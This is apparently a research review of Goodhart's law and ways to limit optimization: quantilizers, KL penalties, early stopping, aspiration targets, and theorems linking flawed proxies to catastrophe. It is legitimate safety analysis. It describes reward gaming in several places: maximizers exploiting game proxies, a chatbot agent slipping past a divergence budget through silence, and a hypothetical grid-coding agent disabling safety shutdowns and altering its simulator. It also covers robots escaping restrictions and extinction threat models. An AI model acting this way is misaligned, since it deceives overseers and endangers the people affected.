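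The result changes if the proxy can also underrate good actions, because a quantilizer may then do harm by avoiding an excellent action that the proxy scores too low. If the proxy can underrate actions without limit but overrate them only a little, either pure imitation or pure optimization has the best guarantee. If it can be wrong without limit in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee. Carey's *When to use quantilization* adds that different values of q give the best available trade-offs between the proxy score and the guaranteed implicit reward.

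Carey then tested quantilizers in three games with misleading proxies. He trained a neural network to imitate the best-scoring fraction q of human demonstrations, with q between 0.5 and 0.01. For comparison, he trained another network to imitate all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent to maximize the proxy.

| Game | Proxy | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
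| Hopper | How far a one-legged robot leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | The game's score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers got a higher true reward than the maximizers in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but larger values of q hardly helped. In the other two games, quantilizing did somewhat worse than imitating everybody. So most of the safety margin came from copying people, and quantilizing clearly added to it only in Hopper with q = 0.01.

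Video Pinball was the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied, yet quantilizing did best in Hopper. The networks only approximated a quantilizer, and they may have had too little training data. Carey had 3,835 demonstrations of Hopper but only 380 of Video Pinball, so the best 1% of the pinball demonstrations was about four games.

Larger tests are hard to set up. The LessWrong forum's entry *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In *Scalable Soft Optimization*, Benjamin Kolb proposes a way to build one with standard reinforcement learning. The agent would get the same full credit for every run that scores above a threshold, and a penalty would keep it close to the base policy. One obstacle is that in an unpredictable environment some runs pass the threshold by luck, and an agent that imitates them may learn to gamble.

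### Setting the limit by the proxy's reliability

Designers need not guess q if they can measure how good the proxy is. Suppose they compare proxy scores with careful human judgements on actions drawn from the base policy, and find an average error of k. An error is never negative, so it can take the place of harm in Taylor's proof. The quantilizer's average error is therefore at most k/q, and its true value is at least

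average proxy score − k/q.

The best q maximizes this guaranteed value. If proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the quantilizer's average proxy score is 1 − q/2, and the best choice is q = √(2k). With an average error k of 0.02, q should be 0.2, which guarantees a true value of 0.8. If the designers reduce the proxy's average error to 0.005, the system can optimize harder, with q at 0.1, and the guarantee rises to 0.9.

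Under other assumptions about the error, the best design resembles a quantilizer but also excludes the highest-scoring actions, where the proxy is least reliable.

The weak point is measuring the proxy's error. A test on 10,000 ordinary actions will probably not include an action that people take once in a million decisions. If that action is disastrous and the proxy rates it highly, the measured error will be too small and the chosen q too low.

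### Knowing when to stop training

Another design trains on the proxy as usual but stops early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to calculate when to stop. As in the theorems on hackable proxies, each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy scores higher the further it lies in that direction.

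Training starts with a point inside the solid and moves it in the direction of the proxy. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, the true reward rises at first too. Eventually the point hits a face and has to slide along it, which turns it away from the proxy's direction. If the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.

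Suppose the designers know that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ = 30°. The table shows a training run that hits two faces, with both rewards scaled to length 1.

| Part of the run | Angle between movement and proxy | Proxy gain per unit of distance | True gain per unit, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the solid | 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Along one face | 40° | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Along the next face | 70° | 0.34 | −0.17 |

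If the movement is 70° from the proxy, it may be 100° from the true reward, so continuing could lower the true reward. In general, this risk begins when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ, which is 0.5 here. The designers should stop when they reach the second face. If they know θ, they can detect the risk from the proxy score's rate of improvement, but not from the score alone.

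Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states, with 30,400 combinations of environment, proxy and true reward. Ordinary training made the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of the experiments. With the correct θ, the stopping rule prevented the fall every time.

However, the rule reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any true reward within θ of the proxy might fall. In the 80.7% of experiments where more training would not have lowered the true reward, stopping early could only lose reward.

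The guarantee also depends on the designers' estimate of θ. If they overestimate this angle, they stop too soon but stay safe. If they underestimate it, the result may be as bad as ordinary training. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind the proxy or from expert judgements of the true reward. The rule requires knowing how often a policy takes each action in each state, which takes a lot of computation to estimate for a large system.

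### When the base policy is only an imitation

Quantilizers and KL penalties both keep a system close to a base policy. In practice, the base policy is usually a model trained to predict what people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model gives much less protection than staying close to people's actual behavior.

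In a situation unlike anything in its training data, a good predictor of human behavior might give some drastic action a probability of one in a thousand, because the data don't rule it out. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can then take that action one time in ten, even if no human ever would.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem persists even for an ideal predictor. Their predictor gives weight to every computer program that could have produced the behaviour seen so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that imitates people well, another imitates them identically until some new event happens, then maximizes reward. Both fit the past equally well, so if the switch adds 20 bits, the second program has at least 2⁻²⁰ of the first one's weight, or about one part in a million.

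An agent can exploit this by waiting for the new event and then acting as the second program predicts. The switch adds a KL divergence of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats. After that, maximizing reward adds no more divergence, because the predictor now predicts that behavior. More training data barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

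They looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and another was the base policy for an agent that played a teacher. The proxy was how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. A fixed penalty for each word or word fragment worked poorly because the agent either ignored it after finding a high-reward strategy or, if the penalty was larger, never learned one. So they gave the agent a strict budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

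The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so a long exchange of silences scored well. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After those, the base policy gave more silence a high probability, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent could do this reliably with a budget of 20 nats and with moderate success at 10. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations, even though the budget per word was smaller.

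A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the base policy would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent after a student says "I didn't want to bother you". When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model over the agent limited to 10 nats 85% of the time, and over the agent limited to 20 nats 89% of the time. Both agents were worse than the original model, though the tighter limit did somewhat less damage.

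The harm in the experiment was a rude chatbot, and the result does not confirm the whole theorem. The ideal predictor cannot be built, and silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to reward. The experiment does show that a limit on total divergence can be easy to get around if the exploit is a pattern that the base model readily continues.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps every plausible model of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model assigns a 40% chance to a driver braking and 60% to swerving, while another assigns 90% and 10%. The cautious imitator brakes 40% of the time, swerves 10%, and asks a human for help the remaining 50%. If one of its models is right, it never gives an action more probability than the person would, so limiting how far a system departs from the imitator also limits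 how far it departs from the person. The imitator asks for help less often as it learns. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large model, and Cohen and colleagues accept that it might hold back a system with superhuman abilities.

### Aiming for a target

The researchers in Jobst Heitzig's SatisfIA project want to drop maximization altogether. Their agent has a target, called an aspiration, and acts so that its expected total equals that target. Exceeding the target counts as a failure, whereas a satisficer would accept any higher total, including the maximum.

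The agent first works out the highest and lowest expected totals it could reach from each state, and it can meet any target between them. At each step, it picks an action that suits the target, or mixes one that would fall short with one that would overshoot. It then adjusts the target for the rest of the task based on what happened.

For example, an agent might want to get three apples on average. A bus reaches the market in time with probability 2/3, and the market sells packs of three. The agent can buy one pack or two, so taking the bus gives between 2 and 4 apples on average. Its target of 3 is halfway through that range. If it arrives, it can get between 3 and 6 apples, so it moves its target to the halfway point of the new range, 4.5, and buys one pack or two with equal probability. On average it brings home 2/3 × 4.5 = 3 apples.

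Meeting a target on average does not guarantee safety. SatisfIA's researchers warn that an agent asked to restore the Earth's average temperature could randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, so their design looks for moderate actions at every step. Many policies can meet a target, while usually only one or a few maximize a score, so designers can favor policies that change little or behave predictably. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends this approach to several targets at once, and notes that with a single target a small change turns the method into a kind of quantilizer.

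The proof that the agent meets its target assumes an accurate model of the world. The project also requires designers to write the decision rule by hand, so that training cannot produce a hidden maximizer. That rules out systems in which one large neural network makes the decisions, as in most of today's agents.

### The pressure to relax the limit

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that optimization should be limited in all general-purpose AI. They argue that no formal objective fully captures what developers want, and that training on limited data widens the gap. Whether strong optimization then helps or harms depends on how extreme the errors can be relative to true quality, and nobody can measure that for something as vague as human preferences. Because developers can't tell in advance where more optimization becomes harmful, Maier and colleagues conclude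 that a limit is needed, and suggest stopping training early "to leave a safety margin" or restricting the model's capacity.

They consider a harmful outcome a plausible default but don't prove it. Their main premise also makes the limit hard to set, because if nobody can locate the breaking point, designers can't tell whether a proposed limit falls before it. Taylor, Karwowski and colleagues avoid this difficulty only by assuming that designers know something about the base policy or the proxy's error.

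Even a well-chosen limit only helps if the people who benefit from loosening it leave it in place. Suppose a base policy causes a disaster once in a million decisions. A developer halves q ten times, from 1 to about 0.001, and tries 100 decisions at each of the eleven settings. The proxy score improves every time. Even in the worst case, where each halving doubles the risk, the chance of seeing a disaster during these trials is about 20%. The developer will therefore probably make the mistake NASA officials made with the shuttle's O-rings, and conclude from the lack of a disaster that each relaxation was safe. But the risk may have risen to one in a thousand per decision, in which case the next 10,000 decisions would cause ten disasters on average.

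One reply is that a measured limit is easier to defend than an arbitrary one. If q is set from the proxy's measured error, a developer who wants to lower it has to improve the proxy first. This probably helps a little, but a developer under pressure can also choose a test that makes the proxy look more accurate. Supporters of the approach concede that developers will be tempted to bypass any limit on capability.

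Another reply is that the limit may only need to be temporary. Developers could use a limited system for narrow jobs, such as running experiments on how to make AI safe, and rely on the results when building stronger systems. That plan works only if competitors do not remove their own limits first, and Maier and colleagues do not propose a way to enforce a shared limit. Arbital recommends treating mild optimization as a fallback and making every other part of the system as sound as possible, so that safety never depends on the limit alone.

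## A theorem on capable agents and catastrophe

Maier and colleagues treated harm as the likely result of strong optimization but did not prove that it is. A proof requires a simplified model of the world, and it is only as informative as the model's assumptions are realistic.

### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world as a list of attributes and assumes that people want more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another, and each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and optimizes it as far as possible.

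Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. The true score is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can total at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. The table follows the system from an invented starting point, assuming no attribute can fall below zero.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True score |
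|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true score rises at first because the system started with too little revenue and engagement. It then falls as the robot takes everything from the attributes its objective leaves out. A system that stopped at the second row would have a shortfall of 4.1 and a safety margin of 5.9.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes.

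How bad this is depends on how low the attributes can go. The main theorem requires that, for any level of true utility, the feasible states at least that good form a bounded region, so trading one attribute for another indefinitely must eventually push true utility below that level. Then full optimization of any incomplete proxy can push true utility arbitrarily low, provided a missing attribute can fall far enough. Strongly diminishing returns satisfy the requirement if each attribute's benefits and use of resources don't depend on the other attributes, and the resources needed for an extra unit never fall below some positive minimum.

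The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the attributes may not be able to fall that far. In his example, people care about happiness x and beauty y, neither can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. A robot that optimizes only happiness ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if both started at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both started at 2. The theorem also excludes any measure of true utility that has a lowest value, although utility can still fall under such a measure.

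Neth suggests requiring instead that some attribute missing from the proxy starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Whenever this condition holds, full optimization leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The recommender meets the condition, because without any diversity the best possible total is 17.3, below its starting total of 17.6.

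Both results describe the endpoint of optimization, but not how much optimization it takes to cause harm. Reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, also questioned how well the results apply to current real-world settings.

A proxy can include everything the true objective values and still fail. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can pursue a valuable goal or stay in a state that is useful only as a step towards it. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100 but commits the agent to 99 steps worth nothing, for an average of 1 per step. If the proxy wrongly rewards the intermediate state with 5 per step, only a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent does best on the proxy by staying there forever, and its true reward is zero.

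### Two kinds of ignorance

Marklund and colleagues consider whole outcomes instead of lists of attributes. For a coding agent, an outcome might be the complete future record of its prompts, data and logs. The true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. A designer conveys some information about the true reward, and this information determines the proxy. The agent then learns exactly how its environment responds and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

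They call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent produced them. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. Objectives that train a system to imitate human actions are not consequentialist, so the theorem does not cover them.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two ignorant agents. One knows nothing about its environment or what people want, like a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and stay on the floor. The best average true reward from such an agent's policy is the *contemporary value*, V₀, which roughly represents how things were before anyone deployed the AI.

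The other agent knows its environment perfectly but has an arbitrary goal, such as maximizing the score that a random neural network gives to its camera images. A superintelligent robot with this goal would rearrange the world to produce high-scoring images, which would probably be disastrous. The best average true reward from an arbitrary goal is the *primordial value*, V̄, which Marklund and colleagues expect to be close to zero.

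An invented example shows why the second agent does much worse. Suppose a robot has 10,000 possible policies. 9,901 of them leave it on the floor, which has a true reward of 0.6, and each of the other 99 leads to a different ruined world, which has a true reward of 0. A robot that picks a policy at random gets an average true reward of 0.594. A robot that gives each outcome a random score and then brings about the highest-scoring one is choosing among 100 outcomes, 99 of them ruinous, so its average is 0.006. The second robot has no such safety margin because it can reach any outcome it chooses.

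Performance is catastrophic if the average true reward is below a safety threshold, V†. The threshold can be anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 up to V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward that the agent with an arbitrary goal obtains. If the threshold equals V₀, performance slightly worse than the status quo counts as catastrophic, so the seriousness of the result depends on the threshold.

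Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Random changes would rarely get past review, let alone cause a blackout. But if the proxy rewards few outages and good results in periodic simulations, a capable agent could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that it still produces good results. Recorded outages would fall while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rose.

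The assumption that uninformed behaviour is safe is more plausible in some environments than in others. An untrained robot in a living room can do little damage, but random commands to the valves of a chemical plant might do a lot.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

Theorem 1 gives the minimum information that a proxy must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay at or above the threshold:

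I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ b), where b = V̄ + σ̄/2.

The left side is the *mutual information* between the true reward r\* and the proxy r̂, which measures how many bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. The designer must convey at least that many bits, whether through code, written rules or human comparisons. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that does so with probability b. The *attainability*, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The theorem uses the value of p for the most attainable outcome.

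Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline b is 0.01, and attainability is one in a million. Then

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

Dividing by one in a million gives about 2.3 million bits, or 291 kilobytes. Under the theorem's assumptions, any proxy with less information leads to catastrophic performance. A proxy with more may still do so, because the bound is only a minimum requirement.

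With these numbers, the required information would fit in a file smaller than a typical phone photo. If designers collected it by asking people to choose between pairs of outcomes, they would need at least 2.3 million choices, because each choice would convey at most one bit. That is 23 times as many pairs as Gao and colleagues labelled, which would be expensive with human judges but feasible for a large company.

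### Why the two factors multiply

Marklund and colleagues explain the bound with a toy problem in which every outcome is either safe, worth 1, or unsafe, worth 0. To keep the numbers small, suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and a quarter are attainable. We can select the attainable outcomes by sorting all outcomes at random into four equal groups and picking one group at random.

The designer has to finish the proxy before learning which group was chosen. The agent will bring about the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score, so that outcome must be safe in enough of the groups.

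If the proxy carries no information, the favourite in each group is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% in one group takes at least 2.33 bits of information. Safety is independent across groups, so information about one doesn't help with the others, and doing the same for four groups takes at least 9.3 bits.

The designer can't save information by concentrating on some of the groups. Guaranteeing that the favourite is safe in two groups and ignoring the other two would also give a safe outcome about half the time, but each guarantee takes log₂(100) = 6.64 bits, for a total of 13.3 bits.

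When attainability is one in a million, there are a million groups instead of four. The KL factor is therefore the information needed to identify a safe outcome reliably enough, and the attainability factor is the number of alternatives needed in case some are unattainable. Marklund and colleagues compare this list of alternatives to a contingency plan.

### From kilobytes to terabytes

Marklund and colleagues nevertheless argue that a safe proxy would need a prohibitive amount of information. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

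The bound grows in proportion to the number of outcomes in the plan. If attainability were one in a trillion, the earlier figure of 291 kilobytes would become 291 gigabytes. Terabytes for each outcome would be much harder to justify, because the KL factor measures the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe it fully. That factor rises only slowly as the baseline falls, even when the baseline is extremely low.

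| Baseline, b | KL factor | Bound if attainability is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 bits | 0.29 megabytes |
| 0.0001 | 5.6 bits | 0.71 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 165 bits | 21 megabytes |

For the KL factor alone to reach a terabyte, the baseline would have to be a decimal point followed by nearly five trillion zeros.

That is more plausible than it sounds. Nearly every possible terabyte of data is random noise, and the records of a working power company are an extremely small share of the rest. But such records are rare because they are highly structured, and people can often describe structure briefly. The four-word instruction "keep the logs readable" would rule out almost all the noise.

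Theorem 1 excludes this kind of shortcut by assuming that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives the agent no information about any other blackout. The argument for terabytes therefore holds only if safe outcomes are extremely rare and share no feature that a designer could identify. Those two conditions are hard to satisfy together. Ruling out noise would still leave many orderly but harmful outcomes, and nobody knows how much information it would take to rule those out.

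### Learning from similar outcomes

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to an extreme form of generalization. They divide outcomes into known categories, or cells, so that all outcomes in a cell have the same true reward and the rewards of different cells are unrelated. The bound keeps the same form, but attainability now means the chance that the agent can reach any outcome in a given cell.

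They argue that this probably does not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. If the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the agent is no more likely to reach the cell than to reach one particular outcome in it.

The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable one time in a million. If they are always attainable together, the earlier bound stays at 2.3 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the bound falls to 3.7 bits.

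Real cases probably fall between these extremes. "The grid runs for a month without a blackout" covers an enormous number of possible logs, and operators can often achieve it without choosing a particular log in advance. But outcomes in such a broad category may differ in true reward. For example, a month without a blackout is not a success if the agent achieved it by disabling the safety shutdowns.

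Theorem 1 also assumes that what people want is independent of which outcomes are attainable. (How policies lead to those outcomes can still depend on what people want, which is why random behaviour can be safe.) People have in fact spent centuries making good outcomes easier to reach, for example by building hospitals and fitting safety valves. If half of all attainable outcomes were safe, an agent with an arbitrary goal could meet a threshold of 0.5 with no information from its designer. But greater capability might weaken this protection, since a superintelligent agent could reach many outcomes that nobody had prepared for.

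### Goldilocks' law

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that fully optimizes its proxy. Marklund and colleagues also study an agent with a KL penalty that keeps it near a starting mix of policies. This mix gives equal probability to the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. The agent follows the same exponential rule as in the railway example, with optimization pressure λ in place of k, so a larger λ lets the agent move further from this mix.

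Theorem 3, called Goldilocks' law, shows that for any limit on information, however small, some proxy within the limit and some positive level of pressure together give an average true reward above V₀. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in how good they turn out to be.

For the proof, they construct a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding random noise. Making η smaller reduces the proxy's information as far as one likes. As λ increases from zero, the average true reward initially rises at the rate

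η × (average variance of true reward among the starting policies).

This rate is positive, so a small enough push always helps.

The improvement may be tiny. Suppose one starting policy is worth 0.8 and the other 0.4, and the designer can't tell which is which, so V₀ is 0.6 and the variance is 0.04. If η is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average true reward initially rises by 0.004 per unit of λ. Even unlimited pressure would raise it only to about 0.6045, because the noise is much larger than the signal.

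There is no decline in this case because neither policy is ruinous. In the example with 99 ruined worlds, strong pressure would select the outcome with the most favourable noise, which would almost certainly be a ruined world. Weak pressure would leave the robot near its starting mix, where ruined worlds are rare. Marklund and colleagues expect capable agents to show this rise and fall, much as true reward eventually fell when Pan and colleagues enlarged some of their networks.

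Theorem 3 proves that a useful level of pressure exists but doesn't show how to find it. That level depends on the true reward and the real environment, and designers who knew both wouldn't need a proxy. The theorem also doesn't locate the point where more pressure starts to do harm, so the size of the safety margin remains unknown.

Goldilocks' law also doesn't apply to every flawed proxy. The proof uses a proxy constructed so that its errors are independent of the true reward. If a proxy ranked the policy worth 0.4 above the one worth 0.8, even the slightest optimization pressure would make things worse. Designers who already have a flawed proxy therefore can't conclude from the law that a safe and useful level of optimization exists for it.

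Marklund and colleagues suggest two familiar ways to limit optimization pressure, early stopping and staying close to a base policy, and acknowledge that both also limit how much good a system can do. They leave open whether their results apply to most current systems, which developers train for a limited time and then deploy with fixed weights. Such a system may never explicitly optimize an objective after training, although it might behave as if it did. Rohin Shah, who edits the Alignment Newsletter, doubts that AI systems will by default be well modeled as expected utility maximizers, though he thinks his is probably a minority view.

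### Objectives that people can revise

The contingency plan in Theorem 1 is so long because the designer must specify the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. In the toy problem, a designer who knew which of the four groups was attainable would need only 2.33 bits instead of 9.3. With a million groups, that designer would still need only 2.33 bits, instead of 2.3 million.

Marklund and colleagues therefore see promise in updating the proxy while the agent works. The designer can give feedback on what the agent does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want. The researchers do not prove that this prevents catastrophe and leave that question to future research.

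Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved some results of this kind in their own model, where a person can replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. If the robot could destroy any amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a negligible gain in the proxy, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

The result is better if everything the robot takes from attributes the proxy omits goes into the attributes it includes. The person can then choose the attributes that currently add the most true utility for the resources they use. Small improvements in the proxy will also improve true utility, as long as the person updates the proxy before the ranking of attributes changes. The *Alignment Newsletter* points out that the frequency of updates matters even if every change to the world can be undone.

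The strongest guarantee also requires the robot to leave missing attributes unchanged. If the proxy always contains the attributes with the highest and lowest returns, true utility converges to its maximum. In the first row of the recommender table, for example, the robot would move resources from diversity, at 6.8, to revenue, at 2. The person would then choose a new pair.

Neth replies that to choose the pair, the person has to know how much each attribute matters at every stage. If people could measure that, they would hardly need a proxy. He considers a less demanding plan: people stop the system when things get worse, then write a better proxy. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, but this may also be hard, because harm can appear late and unrelated events can hide it or cause a false alarm. The plan also requires the system to let people switch it off.

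### One dangerous level, or one for each goal

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) study the more extreme claim that virtually any goal people specify would cause human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They call this the weak version of "extinction-level Goodhart's law" and take no position on whether it is true.

A claim like this can mean either that every flawed goal has its own dangerous level of optimization, or that there is a single level beyond which virtually every flawed goal is dangerous. Suppose there are three flawed goals, which become dangerous at 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 units of optimization. Both readings are then true, with 1,000,000 as the common level. But a developer can't use that level to tell how much optimization is safe for a particular goal, because the first two goals become dangerous well below it, and at different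 levels. If there are infinitely many possible goals, there may be no common level at all.

A developer needs to know how much optimization would cause harm for the goal they are using. Kovarik and colleagues distinguish their weak version from a "quantitative version", which would estimate this amount and how it depends on the goal. With such an estimate, developers could judge whether a better proxy would widen the safety margin enough, and whether minor harm would occur before major harm, as a warning.

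Theorem 1 supplies only part of this estimate. It gives one minimum amount of information for every proxy, but only for an agent that optimizes fully, so it gives no dangerous level for a weaker agent. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a series of posts on the same law, notes that someone can accept the law and still be sceptical about AI risk because they expect the dangerous level to be unreachable in practice.

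Kovarik and colleagues also examine what a mathematical model would need in order to test the argument for extinction. The argument has four steps:

1. People cannot specify their values perfectly.
2. A flawed goal gives an AI reasons to disrupt its environment, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Taken far enough, this disruption kills everyone, since people depend on the environment.
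4. Restrictions on the AI will fail if it is powerful enough.

They illustrate the last step with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or use a trick nobody foresaw.

A model can test this argument only if it can represent these steps. It can't include human concerns such as "harm" as ready-made labels, because the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument. The agent must be able to take apart nearly anything and have at least one realistic way around its restrictions, and human extinction must be possible. The CoastRunners game doesn't meet these conditions, because humanity can't die out in it.

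The two theorems in this section don't meet the standard either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the things people value as basic quantities. Marklund and colleagues assign a true reward to each outcome directly and assume that good outcomes are rare, without deriving this from how the world works. Their conclusion depends on that assumption, so anyone who doubts that good outcomes are so rare or so unrelated can reasonably reject it.

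Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting all their conditions would be too complex for rigorous proofs. Experiments might require building the systems people fear. The danger could therefore be real but "invisible" to current scientific methods, so the lack of a convincing proof is only weak evidence of safety. But they think researchers may be able to split the problem into parts and study each in a simpler model. The bound in Theorem 1 suggests one such part, which is how far a judgement about one outcome carries over to others. Researchers could begin to measure this in today's reward models without building a dangerous agent.
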